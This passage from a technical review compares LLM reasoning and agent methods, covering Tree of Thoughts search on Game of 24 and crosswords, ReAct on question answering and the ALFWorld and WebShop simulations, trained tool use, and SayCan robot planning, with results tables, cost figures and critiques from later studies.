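|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3 |
| One chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Direct answer, then up to ten revisions | 27 |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49 |
| Tree, keeping one partial solution | 45 |
| Tree, keeping five | 74 |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, which left few correct answers for self-consistency to count.

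"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right. On most tasks this is only a theoretical limit, because the user can't tell which attempt to trust. But in Game of 24, a short program can check whether an expression uses the right numbers and equals 24. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) does this with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Best of 100 is therefore a usable method here, and a much fairer baseline for the tree than a single chain. The tree still solved 25 more puzzles than the best of 100 chains.

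Sampling more chains would probably not have closed the gap quickly. If GPT-4 had a 4% chance of solving each puzzle, 100 independent attempts would have solved about 98% of them. They solved only 49%, so its chance on many puzzles must have been far lower, presumably because it kept choosing the same bad openings. Tree of Thoughts makes the model consider several openings before it commits to one.

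### What the search cost

| Method | Tokens generated per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | $0.13 | 33 |
| Best of 100 chains | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49 |
| Tree | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74 |

The tree generated about 80 times as many tokens as one chain. It solved more puzzles than 100 chains did, but each solved puzzle cost slightly more at the listed prices, about $1.00 compared with $0.96.

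However, the tree's listed price looks doubtful. Yao and colleagues list fewer prompt and generated tokens for the tree than for 100 chains, but a higher cost. At the rates implied by the other two rows, the tree would have cost about $0.38. Either the token count or the price is probably wrong, and if the price is wrong, the tree was cheaper than the 100 chains.

Both methods could also save money by stopping at the first correct answer. Later researchers have narrowed the search. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports solving 81% of puzzles with 15,300 tokens each, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used in the same test.

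Game of 24 is useful for studying search, but a program can search for the answer without a language model. *PEA* (2025) had models write a program that tries every possible expression. This approach solved all 100 puzzles on which Tree of Thoughts had done worst, while OpenAI's o1 solved 60 of them with a chain of thought.

### Crosswords, creative writing and easier questions

Crosswords are a harder test of search because a grid needs up to ten steps, one for each word. GPT-4 got 15.6% of the words right with a single chain. With the tree, it got 60% right and completed 4 of the 20 grids. When Yao and colleagues removed the tree search's ability to backtrack, the share of correct words fell to 20%.

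GPT-4's ratings were less reliable. It sometimes rejected a correct grid because it did not recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". When the researchers let the program continue along paths that GPT-4 had rated as impossible, it found complete solutions to three grids that it had missed before. But the share of correct words fell to 41.5%, so using the ratings to discard paths still helped overall.

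The creative writing task asked for four paragraphs, each ending in a given random sentence. With Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from it and voted again. GPT-4 also scored the results for coherence, giving these passages an average of 7.56 out of 10, compared with 6.93 for chain-of-thought passages, for which it made only one plan. Some of the researchers then compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method produced which. They preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21.

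This is weaker evidence for search than the puzzles provide. The tree method chose among five drafts while the chain produced only one, so picking the best of five finished passages might have worked as well. Revising a directly written passage up to five times scored 7.67, slightly higher than the tree. The tree also cost $0.32 per passage, compared with $0.07 for the chain.

Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score from 86 to 90 on 100 GSM8K problems, and from 82 to 83 on 100 StrategyQA questions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues point out that GPT-4 already did well on these tests and that StrategyQA mainly requires facts, which a search through the model's own suggestions can't supply.

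In later tests, Tree of Thoughts sometimes reduced accuracy. Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 60.0% while using over 200 times as many tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K, and from 26.1% to 4.6% on Blocksworld. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor judgement of their own steps. A word problem usually has a fairly obvious next step, so asking for alternatives gives the model more chances to choose a wrong one.

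### Is it harder to propose steps or to judge them?

A tree search fails if the model never proposes a usable step, or if it proposes one and then discards it. To see which failure matters more, Yao and colleagues split the work of proposing and evaluating steps between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5.

| Model proposing steps | Model rating them | Game of 24 solved, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74 |
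| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19 |

Using the weaker model to rate steps cost 10 points, while using it to propose them cost 43.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, found a similar pattern with Llama 3 models. When the 70-billion-parameter model proposed the steps, it solved about 33% of puzzles, whether it or the 8-billion-parameter model rated them. When the smaller model proposed the steps, the success rate stayed below 2%, lower than the 2.3% it achieved with direct prompting. The researchers recommend using a large model to propose steps and a small one to rate them, which would also save money.

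The second model can be too small to help. With a 2-billion-parameter model rating its steps, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 10.8% of puzzles, compared with 10.4% using a single chain. That difference is too small to matter in practice, though Chen, Wang and colleagues count it as a case of the tree outperforming the simpler methods.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, emphasize the ratings more. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries, as well as Python programs for GSM8K problems. They compared a form of tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete programs and an evaluator picks the best. Re-ranking also benefits from a good evaluator, so it is a harder baseline for tree search to beat.

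To control the evaluator's accuracy, the researchers simulated one that knew the right answers and reversed its scores a set proportion of the time. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, and outperformed it only at about 90%.

Real evaluators often fell short of that. Given one correct and one incorrect database query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 64% to 67% of the time. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was also given the result of running each query, its accuracy rose to about 90%. Tree search still brought no clear gain over re-ranking. On one set of database questions, tree search answered 66.0% correctly and re-ranking answered 67.0%. On a harder set, tree search answered 22.7% correctly and re-ranking answered 22.3%, but tree search took an average of 263 seconds per question and re-ranking took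 18.

GPT-4-Turbo was more reliable on GSM8K, distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones 94% of the time. But the full searches used cheaper evaluators, so they did not test whether GPT-4-Turbo's greater accuracy would have made tree search worthwhile.

A simplified calculation helps to reconcile the two studies. Suppose that at each step the model proposes a usable candidate with probability g, and the evaluator keeps one with probability e. A search of three steps then succeeds with probability

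(g × e)³

If both probabilities are 95%, the search succeeds 74% of the time. If either one drops to 70%, it succeeds only 29% of the time. The two jobs matter equally in general, so a builder gains most by improving whichever is worse. In Game of 24, the proposals are usually worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the candidates for the first two steps could lead to 24. Judging a candidate is easier, because a quick trial often shows whether the remaining numbers will work. An unfinished database query is much harder to judge.

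Searching for longer doesn't always help. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 2 7B to rate partial solutions. When they let the search use about 17,000 tokens per problem instead of about 7,000, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.7% to 53.6%, because the search kept returning to the same few branches. A version of the search that repeatedly dropped the lower-rated half of the candidates reached 58.4%.

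In their Game of 24 results, picking the best of 32 complete attempts took about 2,500 tokens and solved 54% of the puzzles, while tree search solved 84% with a similar budget of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. On GSM8K, the best of 32 scored 53.4%, close to tree search's score. The benefit of tree search therefore depends heavily on the task, even with the same model and rating method.

### Reasoning models without a tree

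The tree still helps newer models that aren't trained to reason at length. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 9% of Game of 24 puzzles with a chain of thought and 88% with a tree. Parashar and colleagues also found a large gain, though a smaller one, and they tested two reasoning models with a plain prompt:

| Model | One chain, % | Tree, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 69 |
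| o1-mini | 77 | Not tested |
| o1 | 73 | Not tested |

o1-mini and GPT-4o are different models, so the table can't show how much of o1-mini's lead comes from its training to reason. Still, one call to o1-mini did better than a tree search with GPT-4o that cost about $60 per 100 puzzles.

Reasoning models did not always solve the puzzle in 2025. In June, *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested three of them on 25 easier puzzles and 25 harder ones, without letting them use code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of the easier set and 65% of the harder one. OpenAI's o3 fell from 85% to 22%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 62% to 32%.

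The most common mistake was declaring that a puzzle had no solution, and after a model did this once, it was more likely to do it again. The test may be partly responsible, because it put all 25 puzzles of a set in one prompt. A model working on a single puzzle could devote all its reasoning to that puzzle and would have no earlier failures in its context.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a much higher score, 99.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a different collection of puzzles. Its method selects a perspective for the model to reason from, without using a tree, and needed an average of only 1.13 perspectives per puzzle. The result comes from a single run, and the puzzles may have been easier than those Yao and colleagues chose. But Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests show that reasoning models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the scores for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 probably understate what current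 models can do.

Crosswords remained difficult for longer. In *CrossWordBench* (2025), o3-mini filled in 59% of words correctly on 7 × 7 grids at its highest reasoning setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 48% without extended thinking and 37% with it. GPT-4 had reached 60% with Tree of Thoughts in 2023, but on smaller grids with different clues.

### Does backtracking inside one chain replace the search?

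When a reasoning model backtracks to an earlier step, it is searching within its own text. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed such searches from models' written reasoning as they played a game. Models that searched more tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. The paper presents this as evidence that searching caused the improvement, but higher effort also gives a model more tokens for other work, such as checking its moves.

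Training can encourage this kind of search. *ToTRL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to explore several branches inside its chain, and the model did better than every other model tested on two versions of the 24 puzzle.

Backtracking uses up tokens that could have gone to separate attempts. Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two uses with equal compute. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a relative of Game of 24 in which the target number varies. They suggest that it did worse on CountDown because training on examples of a fixed search can teach a model a poor strategy, and training it to write out every step can discourage it from working some out internally. As with Tong and colleagues' proof-writing models, these reasons may apply less to models trained by reinforcement learning.

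A model can also fail to backtrack when it should. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a competition problem on which DeepSeek-R1 took a wrong path early in a long chain and never recovered. On a long multiplication, the model found the right answer but failed to verify it. An external search program can try another branch even if the model hasn't detected its mistake, though the program still depends on the model's ratings to choose the branch.

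DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that the model's chains sometimes get trapped in this way, and suggests adding either voting or tree search. Voting raised the model's accuracy in mathematics from 79.8% to 86.7%, which is a reason to run a reasoning model several times, but not to add tree search.

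## What does ReAct gain by letting the model act between thoughts?

ReAct gives a model information that it can't produce by thinking, such as the text of an encyclopedia page or the contents of a cupboard in a game. In the first experiments, it made invented facts much rarer but led to more reasoning errors, and on one of two knowledge tests it scored slightly lower than a single chain of thought. It did much better in simulated tasks such as finding and moving objects in a house, though researchers disagree about how much the thoughts helped. Developers now train models to alternate between thinking and using tools, and no longer need most of the hand-written examples that ReAct put in its prompts.

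### A thought is an action that changes only the text

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from the usual description of an agent, a program that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. By step t, the agent has the context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts, ReAct enlarges it to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. An action from A, such as a search, returns an observation. A piece of text from L is a thought. It has no effect on the environment and returns nothing, but it becomes part of the context, so the model can use it when choosing the next action.

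The model learns this format from demonstrations. Each one is a record of a person solving a similar task, with their thoughts written between the actions. When the model writes an action, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text before the model continues.

For questions about facts, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase. "Finish" gives the answer. The researchers kept these tools weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

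One of their demonstrations asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. It takes five steps:

| Thought, in brief | Action | Observation, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | Search: Colorado orogeny | It built mountains in and around Colorado |
| The eastern sector isn't mentioned | Lookup: eastern sector | It extends into the High Plains |
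| Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search: High Plains | The name can mean two different regions |
| It must be the American one | Search: High Plains (United States) | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| That answers the question | Finish: 1,800 to 7,000 ft | None |

In the chain-of-thought version of this demonstration, the writer, who already knew the facts, states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and gives the elevation. When a model gets a new question in this format, it has to supply both facts from memory. If it doesn't know where the eastern sector extends, it has to guess, and it will then try to recall the elevation of whatever place it named. A chain can connect facts that a model learned separately, as Prystawski and colleagues showed, but not if the model never learned one of them.

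### Searching Wikipedia did not always beat a chain

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM 540B on HotpotQA's multi-document questions and on FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. They wrote six demonstrations for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, then removed parts of them to make the prompts for the simpler methods. For self-consistency, they sampled 21 chains of thought.

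| Method | HotpotQA, % | FEVER, % |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| One chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if needed | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if needed | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored below both a single chain of thought and direct prompting, even though it had access to Wikipedia. The gaps are small, however. In a separate comparison on 500 HotpotQA questions, PaLM scored 29.4% with ReAct, and at that score and sample size, a two-point difference could easily come from the choice of questions.

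ReAct did better on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ by a single detail. Searching without thoughts scored 1.8 points higher than direct prompting, and adding thoughts raised the score by another 2.0. Writing a chain without searching didn't help. ReAct was only half a point ahead of self-consistency. Specialised systems trained for these tests scored 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

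### Two rules for switching methods

The best results came from starting with either ReAct or self-consistency and switching to the other when the first seemed to be failing. One rule starts with ReAct and switches to self-consistency if the model hasn't finished within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. Runs that used all the allowed steps made up only 0.84% of ReAct's correct runs on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER.

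The other rule starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half of the votes. With 21 chains, an answer needs at least 11 votes to be accepted without a search. The idea is that disagreement among the chains suggests that the model lacks the facts. Like the early-stopping rules for self-consistency, this one misses any mistake that most of the chains share.

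Yao and colleagues report that combinations of ReAct and self-consistency needed only three to five chains to match self-consistency with 21. This overstates the saving, since the ReAct runs also use tokens. Each rule for combining the two methods scored higher on only one of the two tests, so a builder would have to try both rules.

### Invented facts and useless searches

To find out why the methods failed, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA responses, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. The table shows how they classified the wrong ones.

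| Cause of failure | ReAct, % | Chain of thought, % |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0 | 56 |
| Reasoning error | 47 | 16 |
| Search found nothing useful | 23 | Not applicable |
| Answer right but worded differently from the key | 29 | 28 |

(ReAct's percentages aren't multiples of two, so they must come from some number of cases other than 50.)

Among responses that reached the right answer, invented content also appeared in 14% of those from chain-of-thought and 6% of those from ReAct. Someone who needs to check an answer would therefore prefer ReAct, even though the two methods scored about the same.

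Many of ReAct's reasoning errors were loops, in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. The researchers suspected that greedy decoding caused these loops, and thought that the fixed order of thought, action and observation gave the model less freedom in how it reasoned. When a search returned nothing useful, the model often struggled to recover. A better search tool would probably have prevented some of these failures, because the one in the experiment needed nearly the exact title of a page.

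The last row of the table means the official scores are too low for both methods. If the sample is typical, counting those answers as correct would raise both ReAct and the single chain to just under 50%. Some answer keys were also out of date. One question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the test was written, and only ReAct found the current figure.

### A simulated house and a simulated shop

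Looking up facts is optional for many questions, but some tasks are impossible without acting. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, the model might have to find a pepper shaker and put it in a drawer. It doesn't know where the shaker is until it looks, and a house can have more than 50 places to search. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, the model has to buy one that fits a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140.

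An ALFWorld game can take dozens of actions, so Yao and colleagues let the model choose when to write a thought instead of requiring one before each action. Its prompt contained two demonstrations in ALFWorld, both of the same type of task as the current game, and one in WebShop.

| Method | ALFWorld, % solved | WebShop, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71 | 40.0 |
| Actions without thoughts | 45 | 30.1 |
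| System trained on human or expert examples | 37 | 29.1 |
| The same kind of training plus reinforcement learning | Not tested | 28.7 |
| Human experts | Not tested | 59.6 |

The ALFWorld figures are the best of several trials. Over six sets of demonstrations, ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst result, 48%, still beat the best result without thoughts. The trained system is a weaker baseline than its 100,000 expert examples per task type suggest. Yao and colleagues mention that a fine-tuned GPT-2 had done much better, but they left it out of their comparison because it was trained on all the task types at once.

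Without thoughts, PaLM often failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done. When thoughts could only restate the goal and the current subgoal, the best score fell from 71% to 53%, largely because the model no longer worked out when it had completed a subgoal or where an object was likely to be.

### Were the thoughts responsible?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that the thoughts contributed little and that ReAct worked because its demonstrations closely resembled the tasks. A later version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), extended the experiments to WebShop and more models.

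Researchers tested ReAct by changing the demonstrations in its prompts in three ways. First, they moved all the thoughts to the start, making the prompt more like an ordinary chain of thought followed by actions. Second, they changed what the thoughts said, for example by replacing them with a placebo that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. In a related test, they added failed actions to the demonstrations, such as trying to put down a bottle before picking it up. Third, they made the demonstrations less like the task, either by replacing 36 names with synonyms, so that a cabinet became a cupboard, or by using demonstrations of a different task in the same house.

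The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games solved in the later version. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games with each prompt, and the other two models played 60.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
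| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One of two from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for their argument. Every model failed almost every time when neither demonstration matched the task, even though the tasks share up to 80% of their actions. In another test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the demonstrations showed how to put away one object but the task required two. The original experiments didn't reveal this weakness because their demonstrations always matched the task.

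This weakness isn't specific to ReAct. When all the thoughts came at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% if both demonstrations came from another task. A team including Stechly and Kambhampati had found a similar dependence on demonstrations in problems with stacks of blocks.

The evidence that thoughts don't matter is weaker. Moving the thoughts to the start helped three of the four models, so they don't have to come between the actions in ALFWorld. But the model still had thoughts to follow and saw the result of every action. ALFWorld also suits a plan made in advance, because nothing in the house changes unless the model changes it. Placebo thoughts made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they cut Claude 3 Opus's score from 56.6% to 30.0%, which is hard to explain if the content of the thoughts is irrelevant.

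Thoughts can do harm. In one game that Bhambri and colleagues describe, the model had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil, saw that the first shelf was empty and concluded that it needed a different one. It rejected the second shelf because there was a mug on it, and eventually failed. GPT-3.5 Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40% of the time.

### ReAct did better in other tests with newer models

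The best reply to this criticism comes from researchers who were trying to replace ReAct and so had no reason to make it look good. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) compares ReAct with acting without thoughts and with a new method in which the model reflects on its present state in relation to the goal before each action. All four models tested scored higher on ALFWorld with ReAct than when acting without thoughts.

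| Model | No thoughts, % | ReAct, % | ReflAct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |

ReAct also did at least as well as acting without thoughts in two other text environments, one based on science experiments and one on adventure games.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B scored zero in ALFWorld with every prompt that Bhambri and colleagues tried. GPT-4o had added explanations to its actions, and the program running the game couldn't read them. The researchers chose not to make the program more forgiving because the other models hadn't needed it. This was consistent, but it means GPT-4o's zero reflects the format of its replies rather than its planning. *ReSpAct* (2024) reports an average of 79.4% for ReAct in ALFWorld, apparently also with GPT-4o. Similar problems might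 have lowered some of Bhambri and colleagues' other scores, such as GPT-4's 26.7%.

The results for ReflAct also suggest that the content of thoughts matters a lot. Llama 3.1 8B solved twice as many games when it wrote about its state and its goal instead of only planning the next action. Kim and colleagues found that thoughts made this model much more decisive. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spread its probability over the possible actions, fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. A bad thought can therefore steer the model towards a wrong action as firmly as a good thought steers it towards the right one, and some games in their tests failed only when the model wrote thoughts.

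None of this answers the objection about demonstrations, because Kim and colleagues based their demonstrations on those from the original experiments. The original WebShop result also remains in doubt. Bhambri and colleagues got no more than 7.2% with ReAct on any of six models, and *ReSpAct* reports 8% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 40% for PaLM in 2022. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) also reports difficulty reproducing the ALFWorld results. It seems that thoughts usually help a capable model to act, but that a few demonstrations don't teach it to handle new kinds of tasks.

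### The cost of reading everything again

Each action interrupts the model, and in a simple implementation the model has to read the whole text again before it continues. If the first prompt has P tokens, each step adds s tokens and the task takes T steps, the model reads a total of

P × T + s × T(T − 1)/2

tokens. A prompt of 2,000 tokens and 30 steps of 100 tokens each come to 103,500 tokens of reading, although the model writes fewer than 3,000. Bhambri and colleagues estimate that their ALFWorld experiments used about 14 million tokens of input and 150,000 of output for 134 games. Long demonstrations are especially expensive in this loop because the model reads them at every step.

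### From written examples to trained tool use

The original ReAct experiments suggested fine-tuning as an alternative to putting demonstrations in the prompt. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worst of four methods on HotpotQA, behind direct prompting, chain-of-thought prompting and acting without thoughts. The smaller models had trouble learning both to reason and to act from a few examples. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best of the four methods. With this fine-tuning, PaLM 8B beat every prompting method on PaLM 62B, and PaLM 62B beat every prompting method on PaLM 540B.

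Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much less well than fine-tuning on ReAct examples. According to the researchers, direct answers and chains of thought teach a model to memorise facts, some possibly invented, while ReAct examples teach it to look facts up. A model can apply that skill to questions that weren't in its training.

Later developers built on ReAct. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a standard control loop for using tools through prompting. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) places it just before Toolformer, which trained a model to decide when to call outside programs. According to the technology site MacStories, Anthropic pioneered thinking between tool calls with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025.

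The Chinese company MiniMax has described how it trains a model to do this. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) writes each run as

(r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …)

where r is reasoning, a is an action and o is the result that a tool returns. This is the same sequence as in ReAct, but the model learns it through reinforcement learning instead of from examples in the prompt. MiniMax mixes agent tasks with reasoning, coding and general ones, and increases the share of agent and coding tasks as training proceeds.

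Training for programming takes place in working copies of software projects. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* says that MiniMax creates some tasks by planting a bug in a project. The model has to inspect the files, run commands, interpret any failures and edit the code until it passes a check. A successful run earns a reward, so nobody has to write out the thoughts that led to it. The model can also practise on far more kinds of task than two demonstrations could cover, which should reduce the dependence Verma and colleagues found on examples that match the task.

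A new practical problem is keeping the model's earlier thoughts. In ReAct they stay in the context automatically, but software for current models often deletes them after each turn. MiniMax (2025) measured the effect on its M2 model:

| Test | Earlier thoughts deleted | Earlier thoughts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tau², conversations that require tools | 64 | 87 |
| BrowseComp, difficult web research | 31.4 | 44.0 |
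| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 67.2 | 69.4 |

*DeepTool* (2026) also found that keeping earlier thoughts helped on all seven of its tests, including a gain of 3.2% on MATH-500. Both comparisons test only the effect of keeping old thoughts, since the model could still think before each new action. MiniMax's model had learned to work with its earlier thoughts in view, so deleting them may have hurt its performance partly because the situation was unfamiliar. The small change on SWE-bench may mean that the code and error messages already contain most of what the model needs to continue.

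Willison (2025) quotes MiniMax's complaint that a widely used OpenAI interface couldn't send a model's reasoning back to it, and that many applications didn't send it back even when an interface allowed it. Instead of writing good demonstrations, developers now have to make sure their software doesn't discard the model's reasoning.

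## What does SayCan need beyond a prompt?

SayCan needs a robot that already has a set of skills, an estimate of whether each skill would work in the current situation, and a language model whose output probabilities are accessible. A chain-of-thought prompt needs none of these. It helps a model reach an answer in text, while SayCan chooses what a robot should do next. A robot can use both, and the 2022 papers that introduced the two methods each describe trying the combination.

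### Choosing the next skill

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, wanted a one-armed robot in an office kitchen to act on requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't operate it. SayCan limits the model to a fixed list of skill descriptions, such as "find a sponge", and gives each skill a combined score:

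p(description | request, steps so far) × p(success | present state, description)

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the description as the next step of the plan. The second is the affordance function's estimate of the chance that the robot would succeed if it tried the skill now. The robot carries out the skill with the largest product, and the program adds its description to the plan. The process repeats until "done" has the largest product.

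Multiplying the two numbers makes sense if a failed skill achieves nothing and a successful one helps with the probability that the language model gives it. Suppose the robot has not yet found a sponge, and the scores (invented for this example) are as follows:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
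| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The language model alone would have the robot pick up a sponge that isn't there. With the affordance function, SayCan selects "find a sponge" instead. Once the robot is in front of a sponge, its chance of picking up the sponge might rise to 0.8, and SayCan would then select that skill by the same rule. In the real kitchen, SayCan's complete plan for a spill was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop.

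### What has to exist first

The skills took the most work. Ahn and colleagues describe 551 of them, although their main tests used only the most reliable kinds, for picking things up, putting them down and going to places. To train the robots to handle objects, people steered ten robots by remote control and recorded 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months. The researchers added 12,000 successful attempts the robots had made on their own. Conventional software handled movement around the kitchen and putting things down, and it required the objects' locations in advance.

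Each skill also needs an affordance function. This can be a value function trained by reinforcement learning, which predicts the robot's reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the prediction is the chance of success. In the main tests, the researchers used a learned value function only for picking things up. Its output was about 0.2 when the skill was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so they rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1.

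SayCan set the other estimates by simpler rules. The estimate for going somewhere depended on distance, putting something down always got 1.0, and "done" always got 0.1. The products are therefore not true probabilities. "Done" can outrank putting an object down only if the language model scores it more than ten times as high.

The program also needs the language model's probability for every description on the list, including ones the model would never write. A service that returns only finished text can't provide these probabilities. A misspelling in a description, or "a" instead of "an", can also distort a skill's score.

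SayCan still uses a prompt, which contains 17 solved requests as examples. Ahn and colleagues tested how many examples it needed by giving it 50 new requests in a text-only simulation. With no examples, 10% of the plans were correct and ended properly. This rose to 64% with one example and 88% with all 17. But about half of the plans made without examples were correct except for the ending, so much of the improvement came from teaching the model when to stop.

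### 101 requests in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 requests, ranging from letting go of a can to tasks that took ten or more skills. They tested it in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged whether each plan would satisfy the request and whether the robot then succeeded, and at least two had to agree. The language model was PaLM 540B except where the table lists FLAN, a smaller Google model.

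| Version | Plans correct, % | Requests carried out, % |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84 | 74 |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81 | 60 |
| SayCan with FLAN, mock kitchen | 70 | 61 |
| No affordance function | 67 | Not reported |
| Model writes a plan, program matches it to skills | 74 | Not reported |
| No language model, program finds the nearest known command | Not reported | 9 |

Affordances raised SayCan's share of correct plans from 67% to 84%, which roughly halves the number of wrong plans. That 84% was only ten points higher than the share when the model wrote plans freely. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* states in its introduction that affordances nearly double performance, but its table doesn't support this.

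The affordance function helped most when the right plan depended on the robot's situation. For eleven requests, the robot started in different places or was already holding something. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the affordance function and two without it. When the request spelled out the steps, SayCan planned 14 out of 15 correctly with or without the function.

The researchers attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance function. Only 16 plans were wrong in the mock kitchen, so the percentages amount to about ten errors and six errors respectively. On long requests, the language model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

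That breakdown leaves out the cases where the plan was right but the robot failed to carry it out. In the real kitchen, these failures were at least as common as planning errors: 81% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 60% of the requests. In a separate test with drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them. A better chain of thought would not have prevented these failures, which often happened because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

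### Explaining the request before planning

SayCan had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Ahn and colleagues added a chain of thought to fix this. The model first writes a short explanation of the request, which the program includes in the prompt when it scores the skills. When a user asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda. This made "find a lime soda" a likely next step, much as writing 24 helps a model with the baker's problem.

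The researchers show three successful examples but don't report a success rate. Their new prompt also listed the objects in the kitchen and included a solved request for "something that isn't a fruit". Either change might have helped even without the explanation.

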